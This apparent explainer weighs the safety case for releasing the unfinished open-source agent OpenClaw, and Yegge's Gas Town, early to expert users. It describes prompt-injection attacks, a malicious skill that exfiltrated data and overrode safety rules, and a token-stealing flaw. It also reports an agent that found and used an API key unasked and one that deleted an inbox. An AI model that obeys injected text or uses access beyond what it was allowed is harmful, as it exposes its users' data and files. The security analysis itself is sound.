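# Releasing unfinished autonomous agent software as open source to advanced users: the safety arguments on each side

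## What is an unfinished open-source agent, and what does releasing one involve?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to reach a goal. With a chatbot, by contrast, a person reads the text and decides what to do about it. Some developers publish agents as open source, free for anyone to download and change, before making them secure. They warn that the software is for people who understand the risk, but security professionals disagree about whether this is a responsible way to release it. The best-known case is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps.

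The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, traced the later names through the project's revision history: CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The software went viral that month, and the last two name changes followed a trademark request from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Steinberger chose Moltbot in response to the request but, according to OpenClaw's own history, never came to like the name. In mid-February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation. The foundation is now a US non-profit, OpenAI is one of its major donors, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions.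 Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, with code from 933 contributors.

### From a chat message to a command

In early 2026 the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard needed some voice memos transcribed, so he forwarded them to his copy of OpenClaw. As he recounted in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the agent downloaded transcription software from the code-sharing site GitHub, installed it, transcribed the memos and saved the text to a document on his desktop. A request like his uses every part of the software.

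A message reaches OpenClaw through a channel, which connects it to a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The channel passes the message to the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's machine, checks who is writing and routes each message to the right conversation. Under the usual settings, a stranger who writes to the agent receives a pairing code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves the sender.

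*Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's technical documentation, describes what happens next. The software assembles a long text, called the context, for the model to read. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available skills, certain files from the agent's working folder, and the conversation so far. A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory is saved text. The software keeps past conversations and the user's preferences on disk and adds the relevant parts to the context when they seem useful.

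The context then goes to the model, which in Béchard's case was Claude. The model can only return text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. But its text may include a tool call, a structured request that names one of the available tools and the values to use with it. In *OpenClaw architecture deep dive*, the blogger amineelfarssi gives the example of a user who wants to send a project update to a colleague. The model returns a call to a tool named "message", with the action "send", the channel WhatsApp, a phone number and the text of the message. For installing transcription software, the relevant tool is "exec", which runs any shell command, meaning any typed instruction to the operating system.

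OpenClaw carries out the call on the user's computer, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. If an installation fails, the output includes the error message, and the model can try another method. The loop normally ends when the model returns a reply with no further tool calls. OpenClaw sends that reply to the chat and saves the transcript.

Everything in this sequence except the model belongs to the harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a connection to the user. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists seven components: the user interface, the gateway, the runtime that coordinates a task, the model, the skills, the memory and the "execution nodes" that act on a device. When Steinberger published OpenClaw, he released a harness that runs on a model made by someone else.

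A skill is an add-on of instructions, and sometimes code, that tells an agent how to do a task. Users share skills through an online registry called ClawHub. Wang and colleagues describe a typical skill as having a description that helps the agent find it, instructions in ordinary language, and supporting files such as scripts. The instructions enter the model's context and the scripts run on the user's machine, so anyone who installs a skill trusts its author with both.

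A person could step in before "exec" runs a command, but by default nobody does. OpenClaw's developers write in its security guide that an installation for a single trusted user runs commands on the host computer without asking for approval, and that they chose this deliberately for the user's experience.

### The security vocabulary

Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page, that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks the agent to summarise a web page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to upload a local configuration file to a certain address. The user never sees the instruction, but the model reads it and may send the file using the same tools it would use for legitimate tasks.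 The standard remedy for older kinds of injection attack is to keep a program's commands strictly apart from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. If the agent saves the planted instruction to memory as a user preference, it can also affect later, unrelated tasks.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. If the injected line tells the agent to delete the user's documents, and the sandbox holds a single project folder, the agent can delete only the files in that folder. OpenClaw has a sandbox, but the user must switch it on.

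The trust boundary separates the people and data the software treats as trusted from those it must check. OpenClaw's developers draw it around the whole gateway, assuming that only one person, or a group of people who trust each other, uses it. Their example is a company that connects an agent to its Slack workspace and lets every employee message it. Any employee can then get the agent to run commands or read files with the agent's own access, including files the employee could not open alone. The software can be configured to keep employees' conversations apart, but it does not give each person separate permissions. A company that wants separate permissions has to run separate gateways.

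Where the boundary lies also determines what counts as a flaw. A security advisory is a report of a suspected flaw filed with a project, which the maintainers may publish or close as invalid. If a researcher reports that hidden text on a web page led OpenClaw to run a command, the maintainers will usually close the report without action, unless the researcher also shows that the attack got past a login, a sandbox or some other control that the project documents. This can look like evasion to the researcher, but the maintainers see the report as describing a risk they have already disclosed to users. The number of advisories is therefore a poor measure of how many ways a user can be harmed.

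Flaws that gain wider recognition receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. One example from OpenClaw is CVE-2026-25253. According to Ying and colleagues, when a victim clicked a malicious link, the browser connected to a gateway the attacker controlled and sent it the token that proves the user's identity. With the token, the attacker could run commands on the victim's machine.

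### What "unfinished" can mean

Steinberger said explicitly in a January interview that his software was not a finished product for businesses, according to a third-party summary, TBPN Digest's *Peter Steinberger built Moltbot for fun not for money* (2026). Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, portray a project caught between staying an experiment and becoming a tool companies can rely on. But software can be unfinished in several ways, and a tool can be unfinished in one way without being unfinished in the others.

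The mildest way an agent can be unfinished is to lack a feature. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw users could not bring a colleague into an ongoing task without losing what the agent already knew about it, according to the developers' release announcement. This was inconvenient but endangered nobody.

Unreliable behaviour is more serious. Ying and colleagues recount a widely publicised case in which an OpenClaw user told the agent not to delete any emails and then set it to work on a very large amount of mail. The context grew too long for the model, so the software compressed the older part, which included the instruction. The agent then deleted the whole inbox, with no attacker involved. The pace of development is another reason to expect surprises. By their own count, the developers shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before work on version 2.0 began, most of them within a day or two of the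 previous one.

An agent may also have unsafe default settings, which apply unless the user changes them. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and its commands run without approval. Whether this makes the software unfinished is debatable, because the developers consider the approval setting correct for their intended user. Such a default therefore can't be expected to disappear as the project matures. Version 2.0 made installation much easier but still left the sandbox off.

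Finally, a project may release software before anyone has written down its security model, a description of who might attack it, which attacks it should withstand, and which it leaves to the user. An undated outline of OpenClaw's security programme lists this document and a manual review of all the code as future work, although people were already running the software. According to the outline, commands outside an approved list are denied by default and the user gets a prompt. According to the security guide, commands are allowed by default and prompts are off. The two texts may describe different versions, but a user who had read only the outline would be relying on a safeguard that, according to the guide, is not in place.

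The guide is long and exact, with a table of common misreadings and a list of reports the maintainers will reject. OpenClaw now has plenty of features and, on paper, a fairly complete security model, but its defaults remain permissive. A cautious prototype, by contrast, might lack half its functions and have everything locked down. Prompt injection fits none of these categories well. The developers write that it "is not solved", and because the weakness comes from the models, every agent that reads untrusted text has it to some degree.

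### What open-source release does

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, a short and very common licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the code, provided they keep the copyright notice. The software comes "as is". Under the licence, the authors give no warranty that it works or is fit for any purpose, and they disclaim liability for damage, such as a deleted inbox.

Developers also cannot take the software back after releasing it. By early March 2026, GitHub users had made about 47,700 forks of OpenClaw, which are copies of the code under their own control. If Steinberger had deleted his repository then, people could still have used and developed OpenClaw from those copies. Maintainers can publish a fix within hours, but it protects a copy only after the person running that copy installs it, and a modified copy only after someone adds the fix to the modified code. By contrast,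 a company that runs an agent on its own servers can patch or withdraw it for every customer at once.

A developer may say the software is for experts, but the licence gives the same rights to a business that wants to sell it to everyone else. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the founder of AI.com promising an OpenClaw service that needed no technical skills and had stronger security. Willison thought it looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a name, but the licence did not prohibit such a service. Copying can also make the software safer. The chip company NVIDIA distributes NemoClaw, which packages OpenClaw with a runtime meant to contain it.

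The maintainers still control what goes into the main repository, what the next release does by default, what the documentation recommends and which skills ClawHub hosts. These decisions affect a great many users, but only those who keep following the project.

### How a harness differs from model weights

Much of the argument about openness in AI concerns model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what a model does. Anyone with a model's weights and sufficient hardware can run it without going through a company, and can train it further until it no longer refuses anything. Publishing a harness does not give people that ability. As Béchard stressed in Scientific American, OpenClaw is not a new AI model. Without a model to call, it can receive a message but cannot work out a response.

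Most people who run a harness therefore depend on a company that receives every request the agent makes of the model. The company can decline a request, suspend an account or change its terms. Anthropic changed its terms on 4 April 2026, when it stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, and moved them to pay-as-you-go billing. Some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). In May the company let subscribers use outside harnesses again, but on a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic's reason was the cost of computing, not safety, but the episode shows that a model company can restrict a harness it did not write, within a day and for all its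 subscribers.

This check is real but partial. The company controls what the model returns, but not the machine on which the harness acts, so it cannot turn on a sandbox there or close a gateway that the owner has left open to the internet. Some flaws do not involve the model at all. In CVE-2026-25253, the token was stolen between a browser and a gateway, so a model's refusal could not have prevented the theft. Users can also switch to another company's model. OpenClaw works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, and Axios described OpenAI as courting the customers whom Anthropic's new limits annoyed.

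The check disappears when users run a model with public weights on their own hardware (a local model), because no company can then refuse a request or cut off access. OpenClaw has made this easy. The version 2.0 setup can use local models already on the computer, and NemoClaw installs the harness and NVIDIA's open Nemotron models with a single command.

Running a model at home also weakens security, at least on ordinary hardware. OpenClaw's developers warn in their guide that small and old models are much easier to manipulate through prompt injection, and they advise against giving such models tools. For users who do so anyway, they recommend turning on the sandbox for every session and keeping the agent off the web unless its inputs are tightly controlled. The largest open models resist manipulation better but need machines that few people own. So someone who runs a model on an ordinary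 computer for privacy may lose the outside check and also end up with an agent that is easier to manipulate.

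## What do developers who release early argue, and what do their critics argue?

Steinberger built OpenClaw for his own use. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted help to "manage his digital life" and a way to explore how people and AI might work together. He has never published a step-by-step argument for releasing an agent before it is secure, but he has had to defend the decision to critics many times, and his reasons have stayed fairly consistent. He gave them in a February 2026 interview (the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*), in a conference talk that spring (summarized in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*), and in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, an essay on OpenClaw's site.

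### The case for early release

Put in order, with one step borrowed from a security researcher, his reasons make this argument:

1. Adults who understand a risk may take it on themselves. "If you understand the risk profiles, fine," Steinberger told Fridman.
2. The people who run the agent do understand the risk, because the developer has told everyone else to stay away. In an email to CNBC that TechTarget quoted, Steinberger called OpenClaw a "hobby project that requires careful configuration to be secure" and said it was "not meant for non-technical users".
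3. A user who follows the instructions can keep the risk small. Steinberger's main instructions are to be the only person who talks to the agent and to keep it on a private network.
4. Real use brings out faults that private testing misses. Steinberger found it annoying that the whole security world took his project apart at once, but he told Fridman it also gave him "free security research".
5. Public code attracts more people to find and repair those faults. Companies that run OpenClaw "are the ones now helping us secure it", he wrote in the essay.
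6. Someone else would build the tool anyway. Jamieson O'Reilly, who breaks into computer systems professionally to test them, wrote that the economics of agents "make widespread adoption inevitable regardless of the security tradeoffs involved", according to Krebs on Security (2026).

Developers who release early argue that they may publish an unfinished agent with a clear warning, and that doing so will make the agent safe sooner than keeping it private would.

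The conclusion contains two claims that need different support. The claim that a developer *may* publish rests on consent. Few critics dispute its moral premise, that adults may take chances with their own files and money. But the claim also requires that the people who run the agent understand what they are accepting and, because consent covers only the person who gives it, that any harm falls on them. It doesn't depend on the code being public, since the same reasoning would allow a developer to sell a dangerous closed agent to experts.

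Steinberger doesn't believe that only experts run OpenClaw. He told Fridman that newcomers to the project's Discord chat had asked him what a terminal was, and that he told them to wait until he and others had worked more things out. "But they would not listen to the creator," he said, and they installed it anyway. A defender can still appeal to fair warning, a principle that requires less of the developer than informed consent does. On this view, someone who ignores a clear warning has also made a choice, and the developer did his part by giving it. Many people would accept this argument for a mountain path but not for a medicine, and the dispute over OpenClaw is partly about which of the two an agent resembles.

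The claim that publishing makes the agent safe *sooner* could be true even if half the users didn't know what they were doing. Steinberger's experience gave him reasons to believe it. Around New Year 2026, he connected his agent to a public Discord server before he had built a sandbox. Its only protection was an instruction to listen to no one but him. Strangers tried to hack it while he watched and kept working.

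An earlier episode, on a trip to Marrakesh, had surprised Steinberger more. He absent-mindedly sent the agent a voice message, which he had never programmed it to handle. The agent worked out the file's format, converted it, found an OpenAI key and used it to send the recording to OpenAI for transcription. He learned that the agent would do this only by using it. Steinberger tells the story with delight, but an agent that finds a credential and uses it unasked is also a fair example of what worries his critics.

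Public review is a separate benefit from public use. In his essay, Steinberger credits outsiders with much of the repair work: NVIDIA contributed engineering time, Tencent added full-time maintainers, and OpenAI supplied a tool that searches for flaws. He told Fridman that early on, one researcher sent a fix along with his complaint, and Steinberger "basically hired him". He wishes more people would do the same, since most report a flaw and leave the repair to him.

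The essay contains two versions of the argument for openness. "Being open is why we got safer quickly" is a claim about speed. "Open is how we get to safe at all" is much stronger, because it implies that a closed project would never become safe, and Steinberger doesn't argue for that. Even the claim about speed rests on an unstated premise that a trial with a few hundred chosen users would have taught him much less. It also requires a value judgement that a safer agent next year is worth the harm that the early versions do in the meantime.

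The last premise, that someone else would build the tool, is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what would have happened without it. Steinberger only hints at this premise. He told Fridman that he had wanted a personal assistant since April 2025, dropped the idea because he assumed all the AI labs would work on one, and built his own in November because it still didn't exist. People later begged him to do something about Moltbook, a social network where OpenClaw agents post messages. He replied that his technology had made Moltbook simpler to build but that "anyone could have created that".

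He also compared running OpenClaw to running a commercial coding agent with its permission checks switched off, which he said every engineer he knew already did. If so, OpenClaw added little risk for those engineers, but the comparison doesn't apply to people who had never used a coding agent. The argument that such a tool was inevitable doesn't justify releasing it early on its own either, because whoever builds the tool still chooses its default settings.

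### The case for holding back

No single critic makes the whole of the opposing argument. Assembled from several of them, with some help from Steinberger, it runs as follows:

1. A warning does not choose the users. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he thought a lot of people were "just spinning this up on their laptop" without isolating it first.
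2. The danger comes from the design, so skill cannot remove it. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, quoted Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), on the "fundamental tension" in such systems: the more access an agent has, the more interesting and the more dangerous it becomes.
3. Harm reaches people who never agreed to the risk. guofei (2026), in *OpenClaw or Open Botnet?*, a post for a Texas A&M University research lab, warned that criminals could take over OpenClaw agents and use them in botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines.
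4. Attackers gain from openness too. They can read the code, and they can publish skills of their own. In its announcement of a security tool named DefenseClaw, Cisco described a campaign that planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about a fifth of the registry.
5. Nobody can undo a release. "The lobster is loose, and it's not going back into the tank," said Steinberger, in *How I created OpenClaw, the breakthrough AI agent*, a TED talk he gave in April 2026.
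6. A developer should not expose people to serious harm they have not accepted if waiting would spare them. A milder version of this appears in Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, where the security company writes that in autonomous agents security and safety "cannot be afterthoughts".

Therefore a developer should keep an agent back until it is secure in the hands of whoever is likely to install it.

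The duty not to expose people to harm is the only premise here about values. Without it, the other premises show that a release is dangerous but not that it is wrong. If everyone harmed were an informed volunteer, the design would still be flawed, attackers would still read the code and nobody could recall the software, but critics would have little reason to object unless they held that adults may not take such risks at all. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that some of the harm falls on people who didn't accept the risk, either because they misunderstood the warning or because they never ran the agent. Steinberger's appeal to consent depends on denying that claim.

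Steinberger concedes many of the facts, including that a release cannot be recalled. Critics see this as a reason for caution beforehand, but in February he treated it as a reason to get on with repairs: "the cat's out of the bag, and security's my next focus."

He also concedes much of the premise about design. Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta". An agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world is open to data theft through prompt injection. Expertise helps a user notice this combination but doesn't help much in removing it, because an assistant that answers email needs all three capabilities.

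In Cisco's DefenseClaw announcement, a company executive describes running OpenClaw at home to plan his children's schedules, check the school lunch menu and track their tennis draws. He thinks that "the people most at risk are the people like me", who have connected the agent to everything and come to depend on it. On this view, a skilled user may be in more danger than a beginner because he has given the agent access to more.

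According to AI Engineer's summary of his conference talk, Steinberger named the same three ingredients as Willison. He argued that the trade-off is inherent in agents in general, not just OpenClaw, and that users need to understand what authority they have given their agents. The recommended boundaries are that a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner, an agent in a group chat should run in a sandbox, and a team's agent should have access only to information the whole team may know.

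He made a similar reply to *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which, by his account, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and "found ugly failures". He complained that the researchers had given the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails, allowed broad shell access and used no sandbox, and then described the results as what ordinary users get. "OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent," he wrote. His reply is strong on the administrator rights and disabled guardrails but weaker on the shell access and sandbox, since a standard installation also runs shell commands without approval and leaves the sandbox off.

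The premise about design is also a problem for the critics. If nobody knows how to build a powerful agent that resists prompt injection, waiting until it is secure may mean waiting forever, and the developer can reply that waiting would protect nobody. The security consultancy NCC Group agrees that the weakness is structural, but proposes that an agent lose access to powerful tools and secret keys once it has been exposed to untrusted input. A developer could build that without first solving prompt injection, and under this approach would hold back only the unrestricted version. The tradeoff is the one Shea-Blymyer describes, since an agent that loses its powers after opening an email is less dangerous but also less useful.

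### What the critics ask for

Prominent critics of OpenClaw mostly do not argue that Steinberger should have kept it to himself. He did receive messages in capital letters demanding a shutdown, but he said they were about Moltbook.

Willison (2026) criticized OpenClaw severely but did not ask Steinberger to withdraw it. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, he called it his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", referring to the space shuttle lost in 1986 and to the idea that people who get away with a risk come to treat it as normal and take bigger ones. He had not been "brave enough" to install the software. He also wrote that the demand was real, that the value people were getting was hard to ignore, and that the "billion dollar question" was whether anyone could build a safe version. The most promising direction he had seen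 was CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, though after ten months he still hadn't found a convincing implementation. Two days after that article, he published notes on running OpenClaw himself inside Docker, a program that isolates software from the rest of the computer.

The Cisco researchers Chang, Narajala and Habler called OpenClaw "groundbreaking" technology but "an absolute nightmare" for security. They tested it with a skill named "What Would Elon Do?", which someone had pushed to first place in the skill registry by inflating its popularity. The skill told the agent to send data silently to a server the skill's author controlled, and used prompt injection to make the agent skip its safety rules. They wrote that OpenClaw "fails decisively". Their main complaint was that security "is an option, but it is not built in", which leaves the burden on users. In response, they offered a free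 scanner that checks skills before anyone installs them.

Cisco's other recommendations also involve adding controls. Cisco (2026) advertises a product that lets employers block or control access to OpenClaw's website on company devices, so that experiments happen "intentionally". The DefenseClaw announcement credits Steinberger with being open about the risks and adds a layer of controls on top of his software. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in companies using agents and paying to supervise them. That doesn't make its tests wrong, but it may help explain why Cisco responds to serious security risks by recommending a scanner.

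Shea-Blymyer doesn't fully side with either camp. He told Goldman that average users might want to avoid OpenClaw, and that most of them are unlikely to fully understand its security problems. But he also thought it was good that hobbyists were trying it first, because researchers would learn a lot before any large company tried it. This is close to Steinberger's argument from real use, except that Shea-Blymyer describes the users as research subjects. Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security company Zafran, told Goldman that there was little chance of suppressing people's curiosity, and advised them to experiment as if they were handling explosives in a chemistry lab.

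Others object to OpenClaw itself but like the idea behind it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he was suspicious of running OpenClaw but loved the concept, according to Willison. He was drawn to NanoClaw, an alternative that runs everything in isolated containers by default and has a core of about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to read. Someone with Karpathy's view would respond to an unsafe open-source agent by replacing it with another open-source agent that has better defaults.

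In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the software "a disaster waiting to happen" and added that "not everything that is interesting is a good idea". Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* compared the agents' social network to a poorly secured virology lab and called for better governance of agents. The comparison implies that users' consent to the risks is not enough, just as a virologist's consent would not make a lab leak acceptable. In NYU's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress*, Justin Cappos, a professor at the university, said that AI companies add features around the clock and that the security community struggles to keep up, which is a reason to slow down whether the code is open or closed.

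O'Reilly doesn't fit clearly on either side. He showed that an outsider could read months of private messages, among other data, from a carelessly exposed OpenClaw installation. He still thinks adoption will go ahead, and he sees the open question as whether defenders can adapt fast enough.

Steinberger has also moved towards his critics. His essay lists restrictions that take some features away from ordinary users. He still differs from critics like Willison and Chang, mostly over who should make an agent safe. They want the software to protect people who never open the documentation. Steinberger told Fridman that he had been "screaming in the docs" at people not to put the control interface on the public internet. He was annoyed when researchers counted it as a flaw that his software allowed this, but came to accept "that's how the game works".

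That disagreement matters more as OpenClaw's audience widens. Steinberger told CNBC that he was still working to make the software suitable for non-technical users, so he meant the restriction to experts to be temporary. Version 2.0 was deliberately made easier to install, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). The informed-consent argument applies to fewer of the users who arrive through the easier setup, so the case for release must depend more on the claim that public use and review have already made the agent safe enough for them.

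## Do warnings keep the software with the users it was meant for?

The consent argument works only if people see a warning before they install the software and those who don't understand the risk then stay away. OpenClaw's developers put warnings in several places, some much easier to miss than others.

### What OpenClaw's developers told users

The most widely quoted warning came from an OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow, who wrote on the project's Discord server in January 2026 that the tool was "far too dangerous" for anyone who cannot use a command line. Shadow added that the general public should not be using it yet, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network* (2026).

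Being able to use a command line, the text window in which people type instructions to a computer, is a very rough test of skill. Anyone can copy a line from a web page and paste it in, and OpenClaw's installer needs only one such line. The remark also reached mainly people who had already found the project's chat server. Everyone else had to find it in the press.

The warning in the setup wizard, the program that guides a new user through the configuration, was harder to miss. In it, OpenClaw's developers called the software a hobby project "still in beta" and explained that a bad prompt could trick the agent into doing unsafe things. They wrote, "If you’re not comfortable with basic security and access control, don’t run OpenClaw," and told such users to ask someone experienced for help before turning on tools or putting the agent on the internet. They also recommended precautions, including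 a sandbox, and then asked the user to confirm: "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky. Continue?" The default answer was no, so a user who just pressed Enter cancelled the setup.

This warning is fairly good because it names the danger and tells unsuitable users to leave. But a user who answers yes still gets an agent with the sandbox off. The wizard also skips the screen if whoever starts it adds the option "--accept-risk", which OpenClaw's developers document for automated installations. If a company builds its own installer on top of OpenClaw and uses that option, its customers never see the warning.

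The developers' warnings became sterner over the year. In early January, in OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), they called giving an agent access to the command line "spicy" and described how a friendly tester had asked the agent on the first day to list the files in its owner's home folder. In the wizard, when the project was still called Clawdbot, they advised newcomers to start with the sandbox and few privileges. They didn't tell newcomers to stay away until the later version.

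By late February, OpenClaw's developers described the software in their security guide as "both a product and an experiment" and told readers, "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup." As of November 2026, the guide's main page, *Security*, instead opens with the software's "conservative defaults" and assures users who keep them that they are "in good shape".

The defaults listed there protect users by limiting who can reach the agent. The gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, strangers get a pairing code, and the agent ignores group chats its owner has not approved. But these defaults don't limit what the agent can do once it has read a malicious email, and a beginner who reads that he is in good shape may not realize this.

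### Gas Town

Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, gave much blunter warnings. In January 2026 he published Gas Town, an open-source program that runs dozens of coding agents at once. The user gives orders to an agent called the Mayor, which splits the work into tasks and hands them to worker agents. Other agents merge the results, resolve conflicts between them and prod stalled workers. Yegge built it in 17 days. AI wrote all of the code, about 75,000 lines, and Yegge said he had never looked at any of it.

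The designer Maggie Appleton, in *Gas Town’s Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, wrote that Yegge repeatedly told readers not to use Gas Town, "in increasingly threatening typography". He divided programmers into eight levels, from those who use autocomplete to those who run an orchestrator like his, and Gas Town was for the eighth. He also warned that it was "expensive as hell", and Appleton estimated that he spent between $2,000 and $5,000 a month. The blogger benn, in *Gas town*, quoted a warning in which Yegge compared the agents to robot chimps: "They’ll rip your face off if you aren’t already an experienced chimp-wrangler."

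The warnings worked on Appleton, who placed herself between the fourth and sixth levels. She tried the program only lightly and did no serious work with it. Others went ahead, including a user in *Welcome to Gas Town*, a Hacker News discussion started by gmays, who described spending about 15 hours on it over a weekend, starting from roughly the first release, and found it great fun. Appleton's friends who tried it in depth told her that it suited Yegge's way of thinking and no one else's.

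That last complaint suggests another reason beginners stayed away. Besides the Mayor, a newcomer has to learn what polecats, deacons, convoys, wisps and the Refinery are. Today in Tabs' *All Gas Town, No Brakes Town* suggests that the strange names attract a few devotees and put off everyone else, and the programmer Steve Klabnik also connected the program's opacity with building a community in *How to Think About Gas Town*. Given the names and a bill of thousands of dollars a month, Gas Town would probably have had few casual users even if Yegge had warned nobody.

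Critics could fairly object that Yegge was advertising the same software he warned people not to use. Appleton wrote that most programmers would find it irresponsible never to look at the code of anything but a throwaway project, and that Gas Town wasn't one, given the effort he had put into documenting and "publicly promoting it". In the manifesto with the chimps, he also told readers, "You might not be 100% efficient, but you are flying." O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code* describes him as running a "relentless campaign" to convince programmers that they are in denial about the future of their work. Gas Town also runs agents without permission checks, a practice that Willison recorded Yegge calling "dangerous and stupid" in 2025.

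Yegge also made money from the attention. By Appleton's account, he earned $75,000 in fees from people trading a cryptocurrency coin that someone else had created and named after Gas Town.

Yegge may well have meant his warnings, believing both that Gas Town was dangerous and that it showed where programming was going. Appleton admired him for building in public what others had only talked about. But an exciting demonstration can distract readers from the warnings in it, and some readers want to try a tool because they are told that only experienced users can handle it.

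In April, Yegge announced Gas City, a broader framework for building systems like Gas Town. By May he had moved all his own work from Gas Town to Gas City, as Yegge (2026) noted beside his essay *Welcome to Gas City*. That same month, the company Kilo opened a hosted version of Gas Town to all customers, according to *Steve's Press*, a press list Yegge keeps.

In August Willison (2026) quoted Yegge's account of how Gas Town ended. Yegge had meant it to be reusable, but had only ever used it to build itself. It worked "brilliantly" with Anthropic's Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7, because the new model would always do "just two more things" to Gas Town before starting on real work. Yegge described wasted effort rather than a break-in, but he could not have warned users about it in January because the problem came with a later model.

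### Who installed OpenClaw

OpenClaw is free apart from the cost of the model, works through chat apps that people already use, and does household chores. Beginners therefore had more reason to use OpenClaw than Gas Town, and fewer obstacles to doing so.

The most common measure of OpenClaw's growth is GitHub stars. Palo Alto Networks reported 85,000 stars and 11,500 forks within about a week in January 2026. The project passed 100,000 stars by the end of the month and had 247,000 by 2 March. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add. Many people who starred OpenClaw never ran it, and someone who got a friend to install it may never have heard of GitHub. The star counts show that interest grew extremely fast, but they are very weak evidence of how skilled the users were.

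Better evidence of unskilled users comes from China. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw News* reported in the spring that people were selling installation services on social media, and that Tencent and Baidu had held mass installations. ClawSpiral is a small news aggregator, so its report is thin evidence of how many people paid. But such a market exists only if some people want the software and can't, or would rather not, install it themselves. OpenClaw Academy, a community teaching site, reported that Baidu was also building OpenClaw into its search app, which has 700 million monthly users. By then the Chinese government had begun restricting the software in its own offices.

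Paid installation weakens the warning in the wizard. The developers told inexperienced people to ask someone experienced for help, and a customer who hires an installer is, in a way, doing that. But the installer, who is paid for finishing the job, answers the question about risk and then leaves, while the customer keeps the agent.

Some users did read the warning. A post on the Chinese programming site Juejin, *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)*, reproduces the wizard's English warning along with an AI's explanation of it. The author took the warning more seriously than most people take any installation screen, but needed a chatbot's help to understand it.

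Guides lowered the barrier further, though some also covered the risk. Codecademy's *Open Claw Tutorial* is for people "comfortable using the terminal". Its list of setup steps reduces the developers' warning to "confirm you want to continue". OpenClaw Academy says students don't need to know how to code for its course on setup and configuration. For its security course, which beginners need most, it says it "helps if you understand config files".

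*The OpenClaw Guide*, written by a developer, repeats other users' claim that "even your mum would use one". It agrees that nobody needs technical skill to get the software running, but calls this "exactly the problem". In *One Week Later with OpenClaw (prev. ClawdBot, prev. MoltBot)*, the product designer Nervegna blames the exposure of hundreds of users' credentials on people who "couldn’t figure out the authentication system". If he is right, those people tried to use a safeguard and failed, rather than choosing to take the risk.

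People also read security guides, but they didn't necessarily follow them. The newsletter editor who published Fernando's *How to Harden OpenClaw Security* wrote that most people "basically ignore security until something goes wrong", and admitted that he was still working through the guide's steps on his own installation.

Other companies then tried to remove the difficulty. Sahara AI's *Introducing ClawApp* presented a desktop program that installs OpenClaw for "everyday users", with "No deep systems knowledge assumed." It argued that even technical people could easily misconfigure OpenClaw, which is a reasonable safety argument for a better installer. But a visitor to Product Hunt, a site where companies launch new products, asked about security. One of the makers replied that they had concentrated on making installation easier and were working "within the security constraints of OpenClaw’s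 existing setup", so ClawApp brought in new users without adding protection for them.

In the guide to its Build-A-Claw installation demo, NVIDIA told people to use only a fresh device or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with no personal data or passwords on it. This instruction is more useful to beginners than a general caution because they can follow it without understanding prompt injection. But without personal data or passwords, the software can't do most of what people want a personal assistant for.

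With version 2.0 in August, easy installation became official policy. The software now looks for resources a new user already has, as InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also reported. These include ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. OpenClaw's developers also moved much of the remaining configuration out of the initial setup, so people can finish it by talking to the agent. Their first example of a simple use is an agent that watches a parent's inbox for emails from school and sends a Telegram message about homework. The parent in this example has no obvious need to know what a command line is.

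### Counting exposed copies

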